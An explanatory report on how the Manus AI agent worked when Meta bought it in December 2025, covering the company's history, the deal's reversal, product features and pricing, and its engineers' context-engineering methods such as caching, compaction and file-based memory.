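# How the Manus AI agent worked when Meta acquired it in December 2025

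## What Manus was in December 2025, and what is known about it

Manus is an AI agent that carries out multi-step computer work, such as research, data analysis and website building, and returns the finished product. Butterfly Effect, a company that started in China and moved to Singapore, released it in March 2025 and sold it by subscription through a website and apps. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the business. The version on sale that day, Manus 1.6, had been released two weeks earlier. Chinese authorities later forced the two companies to separate, and Manus has since released a version with new core software, so customers today use a different product from the one Meta bought.

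A user began a session by typing a request in ordinary language into a box, much as in a chat. A virtual computer then started up in the cloud, and the agent used it to open web pages, run programs and save files until it had a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a working website to deliver. Manus' *Welcome*, the opening page of the product's documentation, compares the agent to "a virtual colleague with its own computer". At the time of the sale, Fortune (2025) listed screening résumés, planning trips and analysing stock portfolios among its typical jobs. In the tests reported in *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search* (2025), from the German technology news site heise online, the agent wrote code, tried it out on a machine running Ubuntu Linux, installed missing software without help and displayed the result in an online code editor. By October 2025 an average task took just under four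 minutes, according to Manus, though long ones could run for dozens of minutes.

### How an agent does a small task

Manus' anniversary letter, *AI shouldn't just think, it should also do*, describes one job that impressed the company's staff on launch day. The agent had made a chart that plotted NBA players' headshots by points scored and shots attempted. The company has not published the steps behind the chart, but an agent of this type would make one roughly as follows.

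The core of the agent is a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of writing how to continue a text. It handles text in tokens, each a short word or part of a word, and model providers charge by the token. The model's context is everything it is given before it produces its next output. At the start, the context holds standing instructions from the developers, a description of the available tools and the user's request for a chart. The context window is the maximum length of the context. From one output to the next, the model retains only what the context contains. On its own it can only produce text, so it cannot look up a player's scoring record or save an image.

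Developers therefore surround the model with ordinary software, called scaffolding (some engineers say "harness"), which turns certain outputs into actions. One such output is a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the web for this season's scoring statistics. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the context. From this longer context, the model produces another tool call, perhaps to open one of the pages found, and then another to run a short program that puts the figures in a table and draws the chart. If the program fails because the machine lacks a drawing library, the error message goes into the context too, and the next tool call will probably be a command to install the library. The cycle ends when the model produces a closing message instead of a tool call, and the user receives the chart. An agent is a system that runs in this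 loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing until the task is done.

The search, the program and the installation all need a computer. Manus used a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine in the cloud with internet access, persistent file storage and permission to install software. Because the sandbox is isolated, a botched command can damage the files there but does not affect the user's laptop.

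The basketball chart might need ten tool calls. A typical Manus task needed about 50, according to *Manus Context Engineering*, a set of third-party notes on the engineers' accounts. Each result lengthens the context that the model must process on the next turn, and a wrong figure picked up early can affect everything built on it. Managing that growth is much of the difficulty in making an agent, and it is done by the scaffolding. Scaffolding was also most of what Butterfly Effect had to sell, since the company built its agent on other firms' models (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Meta saw the purchase in similar terms. In a post quoted in Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent* (2025), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, praised the team for exploring the "capability overhang of today's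 models to scaffold powerful agents". "Capability overhang" means abilities that existing models have but ordinary chatbot use doesn't draw on.

### From Monica to version 1.6

The founder, Xiao Hong, had been building software tools in Wuhan since about 2015. His company Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology dates from April 2022, and a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023, according to a chronology in a legal analysis published by Chambers. The first product was Monica, a browser extension that put several companies' AI models behind a single interface. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in 2024 the business raised $10 million and turned to the project that became Manus. The anniversary letter attributes the change of direction to a prototype that, by itself, rebuilt in one hour a product that had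 taken the staff more than a month. The letter doesn't identify the product or describe the quality of the copy, so the story is better evidence of what the founders believed than of what the prototype could do.

Manus opened to invited users on 6 March 2025. Videos of it at work spread quickly, and so did complaints from some early users that it was slow, tended to crash before it finished and sometimes got facts wrong. In a story carried by Fortune (2025) that month, Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University who had tried Manus, called it "a half-finished product". Between April and May, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. The company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025 and shut its Chinese offices in July. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

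Two numbered releases preceded the sale. Version 1.5, released on 16 October 2025, added what the company called a "re-architected engine" and the ability to build complete web applications. Version 1.6, released on 15 December, added a stronger agent called Max, mobile app development and a visual image editor. Some online reference pages wrongly call the December release 2.0. Manus announced it as 1.6, and the list of posts on the company's site dates Manus 2.0 to 28 September 2026. Version 2.0 has a new harness, so readers who confuse the two releases could easily mistake a description of how 2.0 works for a description of what Meta bought.

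### The sale and its reversal

Meta did not disclose what it paid. Unnamed people familiar with the deal valued it at more than $2 billion and said it was reached in about ten days, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported a higher figure of $2.5 billion, plus $500 million to keep employees from leaving, according to The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025). Meta planned to keep selling Manus as a separate service while building it into its own products. It promised that no Chinese ownership would remain, according to the headline of Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). In its announcement, Manus told customers that subscriptions would continue and that the company would stay in Singapore. Xiao said the deal would go ahead "without changing how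 Manus works or how decisions are made". The transaction closed before the end of December, according to *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note by the law firm O’Melveny.

The acquisition lasted four months. On 8 January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess the purchase against Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer, data and overseas investment. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The order was one line long and did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted. Meta replied that it had complied fully with the law. It had already integrated Manus's operations and now had to separate them. In June, *Meta Starts Unwinding Manus Deal by Splitting Operations, Data*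 (Fan and Griffin, 2026) reported that Meta had finished separating the two businesses' operations and stopped sharing data between them. Manus's *A Note to Our Users* (2026), dated 11 August, announced that the company would become independent again. It also said that, to satisfy regulators in certain jurisdictions, Manus would give some users twelve days to back up everything they had generated since 29 December 2025 and then delete it. On 1 September Manus formally resumed independent operations under its founders, as Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) also reported.

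On 8 October 2026 Manus announced more than $500 million in new funding, led by the private equity firm Boyu Capital. The investors also included the Chinese technology group Tencent. Bloomberg had reported in September that the round would value Manus at about $4 billion, roughly double what Meta had reportedly offered. On 13 October Manus announced a partnership to bring its agent to OPPO's smartphones.

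### Where the evidence comes from

The company never published Manus's code or a technical paper on it. Any account of how the December 2025 product worked therefore has to rely on sources written for other purposes, many of which describe the software as it was in other months.

Release notes and help pages are the best guide to which features existed, and the dated posts show when each arrived. But they are sales material, and they are weak evidence of how well the features worked. In its announcement of version 1.6, the company reported that the new agent did better on its internal benchmarks and that user satisfaction rose by over 19.2% in double-blind testing, in which neither the users nor the people running the test know which version is which. It didn't identify the test tasks or the number of testers, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. The company can also revise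 help pages without leaving a trace. The *Welcome* page had no version number in June 2026, and the company's post explaining the sandbox appeared on 14 January 2026, two weeks after the sale.

The most informative accounts of Manus's inner workings come from its engineers. Yichao "Peak" Ji, the co-founder and chief scientist, designed much of the agent framework and explained it to other developers in a webinar, which survives in Zhang's transcript, *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*. The company also published a long engineering post on 18 July 2025. Engineers addressing other engineers have some reason to get the details right, and these accounts are more specific than the marketing. But the July post predates the rebuilt engine of version 1.5 and the further changes to the core architecture in version 1.6, and the team said it had already rebuilt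 the framework four times. The general principles described in July probably still held in December, but particular mechanisms may have changed.

E2B, which supplied the virtual machines, published a case study that gives outside confirmation that each agent had a full computer to work with. The case study is not fully independent, because E2B was advertising its own service and the most quoted detail, that Manus used 27 different tools, comes from Manus co-founder Tao Zhang. Supplying the machines also gave E2B no particular insight into the models or the instructions the agent ran on.

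Files that users copied out of the sandbox in March 2025, soon after the launch, are the closest thing to direct inspection of Manus. They show only what the company had left on that machine, and they predate the sale by at least two major revisions. The agent's answers about itself are weaker evidence. When heise online's testers asked, it fluently described a multi-agent system, but a language model can describe its own design fluently whether or not the description is true.

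Performance is easier to check from outside, because a tester needs only an account and a task. Independent benchmarks allow a fair comparison because they give every agent the same tasks, but each score applies only to the version on sale at the time, and the tasks may not resemble what customers asked for. Reporters' trials are closer to ordinary use, but they usually cover a handful of jobs, run once each and judged by the reporter. The heise online testers, for example, were quite impressed but found an out-of-date reference to Covid in a strategy paper the agent had written for them. The date of a test also matters a lot. By the company's figures, the average task took 15 minutes in April 2025, nearly four times as long as in October, so a complaint about speed from the spring doesn't show how fast Manus was in December.

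Usage figures come almost entirely from the company. At the time of the sale, it reported that its agent had processed more than 147 trillion tokens and created over 80 million virtual computers. These totals measure how much work customers gave the agent, whether the tasks succeeded or were abandoned.

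## The tasks Manus was sold to do: release notes and product documents

When Meta announced the purchase, subscribers could ask Manus for research reports, spreadsheets and data analysis, slide decks, complete web applications, mobile apps, and images they could then edit by pointing at them. Constellation Research's *Meta hopes to accelerate its AI agent plans with Manus acquisition* (2025), an analyst's note from the following day, describes the work more loosely as presentations, design and a "laundry list" of other work for small and medium-sized businesses.

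The dates of these features come from the company's own posts. The last feature post before the sale, about the image editor Design View, is dated 22 December 2025 in the list on the company's website (Manus, 2026). Some of the dates are inexact because Manus announced the same feature twice. It said Design View was available to all users on 15 December, and again, "starting today", a week later. It listed custom web addresses among the features of version 1.5 in October, then announced them separately on 8 December. Neither the 1.5 post nor the 1.6 post gives a failure rate for any type of task, so they don't show how often a feature worked.

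### Reports, spreadsheets and slides

For a research report, the user supplied a question and any relevant files. Manus charged for work in credits and advised users to save them by being specific. A request for a summary report on the top five AI trends in healthcare would use fewer credits than a bare instruction to research AI, because the agent would need fewer attempts. The agent searched the web, read what it found and wrote the report. If the job covered many similar items, such as fifty companies, a feature called Wide Research split it among sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model working in parallel. Version 1.5 gave each task a larger context window, which the company expected to help with long conversations, but it did not publish the size.

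In December Manus promoted its new Max agent as especially good at spreadsheets. A user could supply figures and ask for a financial model, an analysis or a written report. The company's example was a table comparing competitors' products feature by feature, for which the agent has to find the data as well as arrange it.

Manus could make a slide deck from a topic or from the user's own documents. It built the slides in a web format and converted them to PowerPoint's .pptx format on export, which could damage the formatting. The company acknowledged this in July 2026, when it announced a replacement that wrote PowerPoint files directly, in a notice reproduced in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026). According to its posts from December 2025, the company introduced slides made with Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model, on 5 December and made them editable on 18 December.

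### A web application, from request to published site

Web applications were the main new product in version 1.5. *Manus AI Is the First Agent That Can Read Your Files*, an article on the technology site Botcrawl, describes a reviewer's trial of the feature in late 2025 with the cheaper Lite agent. The reviewer asked for a simple website, which turned out to be "all about dogs". The builder took four to five minutes to start, after which the agent gathered images, set up the project's folders and assembled the pages. The finished site worked, and the agent offered to publish it to everyone or only to selected people. The reviewer put it online at a manus.space address and found the results "surprisingly complete", but did not say whether the information about dogs was correct.

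A site about dogs can be a set of fixed pages, but version 1.5 was meant to also build full-stack applications, which have a server and a database behind the pages. In the October release post, Manus offered user registration and login, permanent data storage, email or in-app alerts, and AI text and image generation inside the finished app. The company's example in December was an internal tool for invoices. An employee uploads an invoice, and the tool reads it, produces a form that the employee can correct, and calculates summary statistics. The person ordering the tool only had to describe it, and Manus wrote the code, set up the server and database, and hosted the result.

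Manus said the agent could test an application before handing it over by running it in its own browser, using it as a visitor would, and fixing any faults it found. For the invoice tool, this would mean uploading a sample invoice, checking that the amounts appeared in the right boxes, and rewriting the code if they didn't. Such a test can find a button that does nothing, but it is less likely to reveal that the agent misunderstood the request, because the same agent decides what to test.

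The company described this problem in July 2026, when it introduced a planning feature that let users read and edit a plan before the agent began to build. Its example, according to the notice in Releasebot, was a user who waits for a full website, finds the wrong layout, a missing payment system or pages written for the wrong audience, and spends the next hour correcting it "message by message". Subscribers in December 2025 did not yet have this feature.

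Users could still correct a site after seeing it by pointing to any part of a live preview and describing the change in words. They could restore an earlier version if the change made things worse. Publishing was a separate step, in which users opened a menu, confirmed the settings and pressed a button. The site could have its own web address, and Manus counted its visitors and recorded where they came from. Posts in November and December gave guidance on taking payments through Stripe and introduced tools to help sites rank in search engines.

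The company saw all this as an extension of the general agent. The Decoder's report on version 1.5 quoted co-founder Tao Zhang as saying, "We didn't create a 'website builder' feature". A user could ask the agent to research a subject, build a site from the findings, analyse the visitor data and make slides about the results in one session.

In November the company publicised a small business that had used the feature, a Singapore flower shop called Noelle Fleur. The shop built a bouquet-preview app without writing code, according to Manus' *How Florist Noelle Fleur Built an AI Bouquet Visualizer with No-Code*. Manus chose the example, so it doesn't show how many other shops tried something similar and gave up.

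### Mobile apps and Design View

Version 1.6 extended app building to mobile apps. The user described an app, and Manus was supposed to handle the whole development process. The release post gives far less detail on this than the October post gave on web applications, and it includes no worked example or account of testing. On 19 January 2026, Manus added a feature for sharing and testing apps, which it advertised as a path to Google's and Apple's app stores. A subscriber in December could ask Manus to build a mobile app but would probably have had to do more of the work of releasing it.

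Design View was an interactive canvas for making and editing images. Manus demonstrated it with a scripted case about a designer named Chloe, whose client wants a living room that mixes Japanese and Scandinavian styles. Chloe types a description of the room, and the agent returns a photorealistic picture. She then clicks on parts of the picture and attaches an instruction to each, asking for a sage green throw, wildflowers in place of the plant and autumn leaves outside the window. She also supplies a photograph of a lamp to go on the table. The rest of the room stays the same. She then makes a poster from the picture, and Manus extracts the words on it so that she can edit them.

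Pointing at an object saves the user from describing where it is, and it should reduce the risk that a new prompt changes parts of the picture the user liked. The demonstration is a sales script, however, and it never shows the one change the client had asked for, a different sofa colour. Nano Banana Pro generated the images. On a phone, the user could press several areas, type or speak an instruction for each, and send them all together.

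### Choosing an agent and paying for it

Users chose an agent at the start of each task. Lite was the economical version, the standard agent had the full system, and Max was the strongest. When version 1.5 came out in October, anyone could use Lite, but only subscribers could use the standard agent. Manus opened version 1.6, including Max, to all users. Free users may still have mostly used Lite, because they could spend their daily credits only on 1.6 Lite, according to a help page from the months when 1.6 was on sale. For quick questions that needed no tools, a plain chat mode cost less than any full agent.

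According to Manus' *What are the rules for credits consumption?*, credits paid for the tokens the language models processed, time on the virtual machine, and outside services such as financial databases. A task's price depended on its complexity and duration, so a user could not know it exactly beforehand, although the documentation says the user's dashboard shows an estimate. Manus charged for each action when the next one began, so an account could go slightly below zero. The user then had to wait for new credits or buy more before starting another task. Storing a finished task or keeping its website online used no credits.

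The company refunded tasks that failed because of a technical fault on its side. By that wording, a user who received a complete report with wrong figures would have had no claim to a refund. These rules come from a copy of the help page updated for version 2.0, and the company may have changed some of them since December 2025.

Prices had fallen since the launch. In March 2025 the cheapest plan cost $39 a month for 3,900 credits and the larger one $199 for 19,900, according to TMTPost's *AI Agent Manus Unveils Pricing Plans* (2025). By mid-September plans ran from $19 to $199 a month, according to *Manus AI Pricing* (Butler, 2025), a guide from the competing agent company Lindy. In October, Notebookcheck's *Manus 1.5 AI lands* (2025) gave a lowest price of $192 a year, or $16 a month, which is roughly what a $19 plan costs with the 17% discount Manus now gives for annual payment. TrustRadius'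 later *Manus AI Pricing Plan Options* lists plans at $20, $40 and $200 a month, with 4,000, 8,000 and 40,000 credits.

A subscriber in December 2025 probably paid $19 or $20 a month for the smallest plan and about $200 for the largest. The number of credits they received is less certain. A dollar bought 100 credits in March 2025 and 200 under the later plans, and December falls somewhere between the two. Customers may not have got twice as much work from the doubling, since the company could also change how many credits a task consumed. It also offered temporary or selective discounts. Lite used half the usual credits for subscribers from October, and Max was discounted by half during its launch period, according to TestingCatalog's *Manus launches Max agent with new mobile and design tools*.

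According to its current price page, Manus gives free users 300 credits a day, one task at a time and two scheduled tasks. Free users also have a monthly limit of 1,500 credits, which was already in the help page from the 1.6 period, so anyone who spends the full daily allowance runs out after five days. Paying individuals can now run 20 tasks at once, up from two on the smaller plan and five on the larger in March 2025. The Basic and Plus plans are now called Pro, which makes old reviews of the plans confusing.

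### Scheduled and shared work

Manus could also run tasks on a schedule. The user described the job, set the schedule and chose where the result should go. The examples in Manus' *Scheduled Tasks* include a news summary emailed at 7 a.m. on weekdays, a table of competitors' activity saved to Google Drive every Friday, and a monthly slide deck posted to Slack. The company advised users to run a task by hand before scheduling it. The page is undated, but the Botcrawl reviewer found scheduled jobs among the features in late 2025, and Manus' *Introducing Scheduled Tasks 2.0*, from May 2026, gives daily digests and weekly reports as typical uses of the first version. That version could start tasks only at set times, so a user could schedule a summary of new email every morning but could not have an incoming email start a task.

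Version 1.5 let several people work with the agent in a shared session and added a library that collected the files from all of a user's tasks. On 1 December 2025 Manus added Projects, which let a user write instructions and upload files once and have every new session in the Project start with them. Before that, someone who produced the same market report every week had to upload the same style guide and repeat the same instructions each time. Projects were open to all users, including those on the free plan.

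A colleague invited to a Project got its instructions and files but not the owner's sessions, which the owner had to share one by one. The rules for updates were less clear. The company told users that changed instructions would apply from the next message in a current session and that new files would reach only new sessions, but in the same answer it said that all existing sessions would keep their old configuration.

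### Connectors and Microsoft's products

Many office tasks depend on information in a mailbox, a calendar or a company database. Manus reached these through connectors, links that a user set up by choosing a service and signing in. Some used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A connector could let the agent act as well as read. Manus's developer documentation gives the examples of answering Gmail messages, scheduling meetings in Google Calendar and updating Notion, a service for notes and documents.

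Manus added many connectors in 2026, so the current list doesn't show which ones were available in December 2025. The best dated evidence is an update of 19 December 2025 that brought connectors into Projects. TestingCatalog's *Manus launches Connectors for Projects* lists Gmail, Google Drive, Notion, GitHub, Google Calendar and custom connections to other services. After the update, a recurring report could draw on a company's live records as well as its uploaded files. Slack is a borderline case because Manus announced an integration called Manus for Slack on 31 October and a separate Slack connector on 31 December, two days after the sale. Manus' *MCP Connectors*, an undated page, also lists Stripe and the sales software HubSpot among its popular options.

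Manus says that when users share a session, it hides output from connected services, including mailboxes, and removes sensitive items such as API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a service. It also tells users to be careful about what they share. Disconnecting a service deletes the saved login.

Microsoft was the most prominent partner. By October 2025 Manus had its own Windows app, and Microsoft was preparing a "create website with Manus" command that would appear when a user right-clicked several documents or images (Windows Latest, *File Explorer to get AI agents soon*, 2025). Members of the Windows Insider Program, who try unfinished features, were to get it first (IBTimes UK, *Windows 11 Turns Into AI Powerhouse*, 2025). In November Microsoft was also testing a connector that let Manus and Anthropic's Claude read files stored on a PC (Windows Latest, *Claude File Explorer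 Connector in Windows 11*, 2025). The user would approve the access and choose which folders to open. The Botcrawl reviewer explained this feature at length but built the dog website without it.

For large organisations, Manus announced on 19 November that its agent would be "available soon" with Agent 365, Microsoft's system for supervising AI agents inside a company. An IT department would have to set it up before employees could use it. The announcement is evidence of a partnership, but it doesn't establish that any company was using Manus this way by the end of December.

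### Features that came after the sale

Manus kept adding features during and after Meta's ownership, and its undated help pages describe these alongside older features. The dates below come from the company's announcements.

| Announced | New feature | What subscribers had in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2026 | Personal agents in messaging apps | The website, the Manus apps and an integration with Slack |
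| 16 March 2026 | My Computer, for work on the user's own machine | Uploads, connectors and Microsoft's Windows tests |
| 30 April 2026 | Cloud Computer, a machine that stays on | A temporary sandbox |
| 14 July 2026 | Slides written directly as PowerPoint files | Web slides, converted on export |
| 22 July 2026 | Plan Mode, for approving a plan before work starts | Corrections during or after the work |
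| 28 September 2026 | Tasks that start when an event occurs | Tasks that start at a set time |

ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that the messaging agents began on Telegram and let users request research or organise data entirely through chat. My Computer could control programs on the user's machine as well as organise files, which went well beyond the file access that Microsoft had been testing. From 18 November 2025, an extension called Browser Operator let the agent work in the user's own browser.

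Before Cloud Computer, long projects were limited because an ordinary session started "from a blank slate" and could not open files from the previous day's chat, according to Manus' *Introducing Cloud Computer*. A Project could supply the same reference files each time, but it did not give the agent a machine where its work could accumulate. In December, Manus could host a subscriber's website, but it had no permanent machine for a customer-service bot that had to answer messages all night or a database that the agent would extend every week.

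## How the agent kept track of a long task: its engineers' accounts

A typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls. As the context grows, it becomes expensive to process, and the model can drift from the user's request. Peak Ji, the company's chief scientist, twice explained to other developers how Manus dealt with these problems. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) set out the principles on 18 July. In October, Ji gave newer details in a webinar hosted by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. According to Zhang's transcript, Ji had reread the essay beforehand and thought most of it still held.

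The webinar is the technical account closest in date to the sale, though it came two months before version 1.6. Ji said everything he described was in production, but he also called one part, a layered arrangement of tools, an experiment. He explained his design choices and gave a few averages, but he did not present a controlled comparison, in which two versions of the agent that differ in one respect attempt the same tasks. Other researchers have run such comparisons on other agents, and those comparisons are the best available check on his advice.

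Ji calls the work context engineering, which means deciding what text the model receives at each step. The alternative was to train a model specially. Ji had done that at an earlier company, where one round of training and testing could take a week or two, and GPT-3 then made his models irrelevant. A change to Manus's scaffolding could reach users within hours. The drawback was that the company couldn't correct a model's behavior by training it. If the agent kept losing track of its goal, the engineers could only change what text the model received or which actions it could take.

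### The loop and its price

At each turn of the loop, the model picked an action, the sandbox carried it out, and the scaffolding added the result to the end of the context and sent the whole context back to the model. A command to open a page took one line, but the page could run to thousands of words, which the model had to process again on every later turn. Ji said the agent averaged about 100 input tokens for each output token.

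Most of that input was repeated text, for which providers can charge less. For each token, a model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that depend on that token and all the tokens before it. The provider can store these in a KV cache. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model reuses the stored results and processes only the new part. Changing even one token makes the stored results unusable from that point on. Ji considered the share of input that came from the cache the most important measure of an agent in commercial use. At the prices he quoted for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a million input tokens cost $3, or $0.30 if they were cached.

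The example below uses those prices and the average of 50 calls, but the text lengths are assumptions, not Manus's figures. The task starts with 10,000 tokens of context, and each call adds 2,000. The model processes 10,000 tokens on the first call, 12,000 on the second and 108,000 on the last, for a total of 2.95 million. All but 108,000 of these are repeated from earlier calls.

| What the cache covers | Tokens at $3 per million | Tokens at $0.30 per million | Cost of input |
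|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,950,000 | 0 | $8.85 |
| Only the opening 10,000 tokens | 2,460,000 | 490,000 | $7.53 |
| All repeated text | 108,000 | 2,842,000 | $1.18 |

The totals leave out output and any charge for writing to the cache, but neither would change them much. At Ji's ratio the model would write about 29,500 tokens, which would add 44 cents at the $15 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output in January 2026. The number of calls matters far more, because the model rereads everything that came before on each extra call. A task of 100 calls would need 10.9 million input tokens, more than three times as many as a task of 50.

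Ji's rules for the scaffolding follow from the way the cache works. The beginning of the context has to stay the same. Developers often put the current time there, and if it is precise to the second, the text differs on every call and the cache can't be used. The scaffolding should only add to the end of the context, without changing earlier actions or results. It should also write out data in a fixed order. A tool's result is often a set of labelled fields, and many programming languages don't guarantee that the fields will be written in the same order each time, so identical information can produce text that doesn't match the cache.

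*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from caching in more than 500 sessions of a web research agent. Caching cut costs by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, caching only the opening instructions saved 78.5%, slightly more than caching the whole context. The researchers had given their agent 10,000 tokens of instructions, and they explained that the rest of the context was small by comparison. On a long task, the history soon outgrows the instructions. In the illustration, caching only the instructions saves 15%, so Ji's rule against editing the history probably mattered more for Manus than the study's averages suggest.

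### Restricting tools without removing them

An agent with too many tools is more likely to choose the wrong one. Manus tried to fix this by loading only the tools that suited the current step, but Ji advised against it for two reasons. Tool descriptions usually sit near the front of the context, so adding or removing one makes the cache useless for everything that follows. The history may also contain calls to a tool that has since been removed, which can lead the model to call it again or invent a tool.

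Manus left all the tool descriptions in place and blocked certain choices as the model wrote. A model scores every possible next token before producing one. Manus used a technique called masking, which overrides the scores of forbidden tokens so that the model cannot select them. Rules in the scaffolding determined which actions were allowed at each stage. For example, when the user sent a new message, the agent had to reply before it could act.

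The engineers made this easier by starting the names of all browser tools with "browser_" and all command-line tools with "shell_". Many providers let a developer write the first few characters of the model's answer. If the scaffolding had already written "browser_", the model could only finish the name of a browser tool.

By October Manus had also cut the number of tools the model chose from. Ji said the model now had only 10 or 20 basic functions and used programs in the sandbox for everything else. He didn't mention the stage-by-stage rules again, so Manus may have needed them less. It still used constrained decoding, a general technique for limiting what a model can write, to keep tool calls in the correct format. Lumer and colleagues also recommend a fixed set of general tools, but they cite Ji's essay for the advice and did not compare this approach with the alternative.

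### Files as memory

A single PDF can fill a large part of the context window. Deleting it saves space, but the agent cannot predict which result will matter ten steps later. Ji therefore regarded any permanent deletion as a risk and used the sandbox's file system as the agent's memory. The scaffolding could drop the text of a web page from the context if it kept the address, or the contents of a document if it kept the file path. The agent could reopen either when needed.

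In Zhang's transcript, Ji says that Manus kept a full version and a compact version of each tool call. A call that saves a report, for instance, includes a path and the report's entire text. Once the file exists, the compact version needs only the path. Ji says almost every action could be shortened this way, because browser actions have an address and even a search has its query.

A saved file is more reliable than a web address because it stays the same until the agent changes it. A news page may change within an hour, and the same search may later return different results. Manus partly addressed this by telling the model to write its main findings into files as it worked, in case the scaffolding removed the originals sooner than expected.

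The agent found its notes by searching file names and looking for particular words in the files. It didn't use an index that matches passages by meaning, as other systems do. Every Manus session started with a new sandbox, and Ji said there was no time to build an index while a user waited. The agent could therefore miss a note if it searched for a word the note didn't contain. The engineers preferred plain text divided into lines because the search tools could then return only the relevant lines. They were wary of Markdown, a simple formatting language, because it led some models to write too many bullet points.

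### Compaction before summarisation

Even when long documents were kept in files, the record of the work kept growing. Ji said that some models accepted a million tokens but most began to deteriorate much earlier, typically around 200,000. They repeated themselves, slowed down and produced worse answers. He advised developers to find the point just before this decline, usually between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, and to shorten the context whenever it approached that point. In the illustration above, the context would reach 128,000 tokens on the 60th call, so it might never need shortening in a task of average length. In a task that involved long documents, it would reach that size much sooner.

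Manus began with compaction, replacing full tool calls and results with compact versions. It might compact the oldest half of the calls and leave the newer half intact, so that the model had recent examples of proper tool calls. If the scaffolding compacted all of them, the model tended to copy the short form and leave out information that the tool needed.

After each round, the scaffolding checked how much space it had recovered. Compact calls still take up some room, and after several rounds there is little left to remove. Manus turned to summarisation only at that point. A model wrote a shorter account of the work from the full versions of the calls, and details were permanently lost. Before summarising, the scaffolding could save the entire context as a log file for the agent to search later. It also kept the last few calls and results word for word, because without them the model sometimes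 changed its tone or style after a summary and had more trouble resuming its work.

The engineers tried many ways of asking the model for a good summary and settled on having it fill in a form with fixed fields. These included the user's goal, the files the model had modified and the point it had reached. According to Ji, this gave more stable results than asking for free text, and the team could improve the form one field at a time.

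Compaction breaks the rule against editing the history, and Ji acknowledged that reducing the context made the cache less effective. The added cost can be modest if compaction is rare. In the illustration, compacting the oldest half at the 60th call would make the model reread roughly 59,000 tokens of newer history at full price, which would cost about 16 cents more than reading them from the cache. If the scaffolding trimmed a little on every turn, it would add a similar cost each time.

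### Tests of shorter contexts

Research on other agents broadly supports Ji's view that models deteriorate long before the window is full. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports severe decline at 100,000 tokens, even earlier than Ji's range, in agents whose models accepted up to a million. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), Zeng, Huang and He kept the task the same while enlarging the environment the agent had to explore. Success generally fell as the environment grew, but better context management recovered a substantial part of the loss. According to *Slipstream* (2026), shortening the context well before it is full had become routine by May 2026.

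Long tasks are also hard for reasons that a shorter context can't fix. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models artificial tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. Success declined with the number of steps, and declined faster when the models worked with a shortened history. The models were mostly small or old by then, and the way their history was shortened resembled plain truncation more than Manus's compaction. The result is a reason for caution about discarding history, which Ji also warned against, but it is little evidence about removing text that the agent can fetch again. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), agents had to make series of software repairs in which one repair depended on another. Longer series remained harder even among runs with contexts of similar length.

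*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for trying compaction first. It tested agents on real software faults and compared three ways of handling their history: leaving it alone, summarising it, and replacing the output of old tool calls with a short placeholder. The placeholder method resembles Manus's compaction because the agent's commands stayed in the context and it could run them again. With the strongest model tested, placeholders cut the average cost of a task from $1.29 to $0.61, and the share of faults fixed rose slightly, from 53.4% to 54.8%. Summaries cost about the same and did no better. For one model, the share fixed fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with placeholders and to 31.4% with summaries. All the tasks were programming tasks, where most of what an agent reads is still on disk, so the results might differ for research tasks that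 depend on changing web pages.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested several of the details Ji described, although they use "compaction" for any shortening and studied mainly summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released after the sale, performed about equally well whether the scaffolding shortened the context at 160,000 tokens, at 380,000 or in between. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, did worse with early summaries when reproducing the results of research papers, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The best threshold evidently depends on the model, as Ji said, and his range may have been too cautious for the models that came next.

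Ji described saving the full history to a file before summarising as a way to recover lost details, but it brought no measurable improvement in these tests. On the research papers, it made no clear difference to the two models with larger context windows, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The comparison covered only three papers with two runs each, so the fall may be partly chance. Even with a log available, an agent may not search it at the right moment.

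Summaries also lost rules. In one programming test, the task came with three prohibitions, such as not using the internet. On average, about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Manus plausibly had this weakness too. The fields that Ji listed cover the goal, the files and the stopping point, but not restrictions. He gave them only as examples, so the real form may have had a field for restrictions. Without one, a summary could have dropped an instruction such as "don't contact any of these suppliers".

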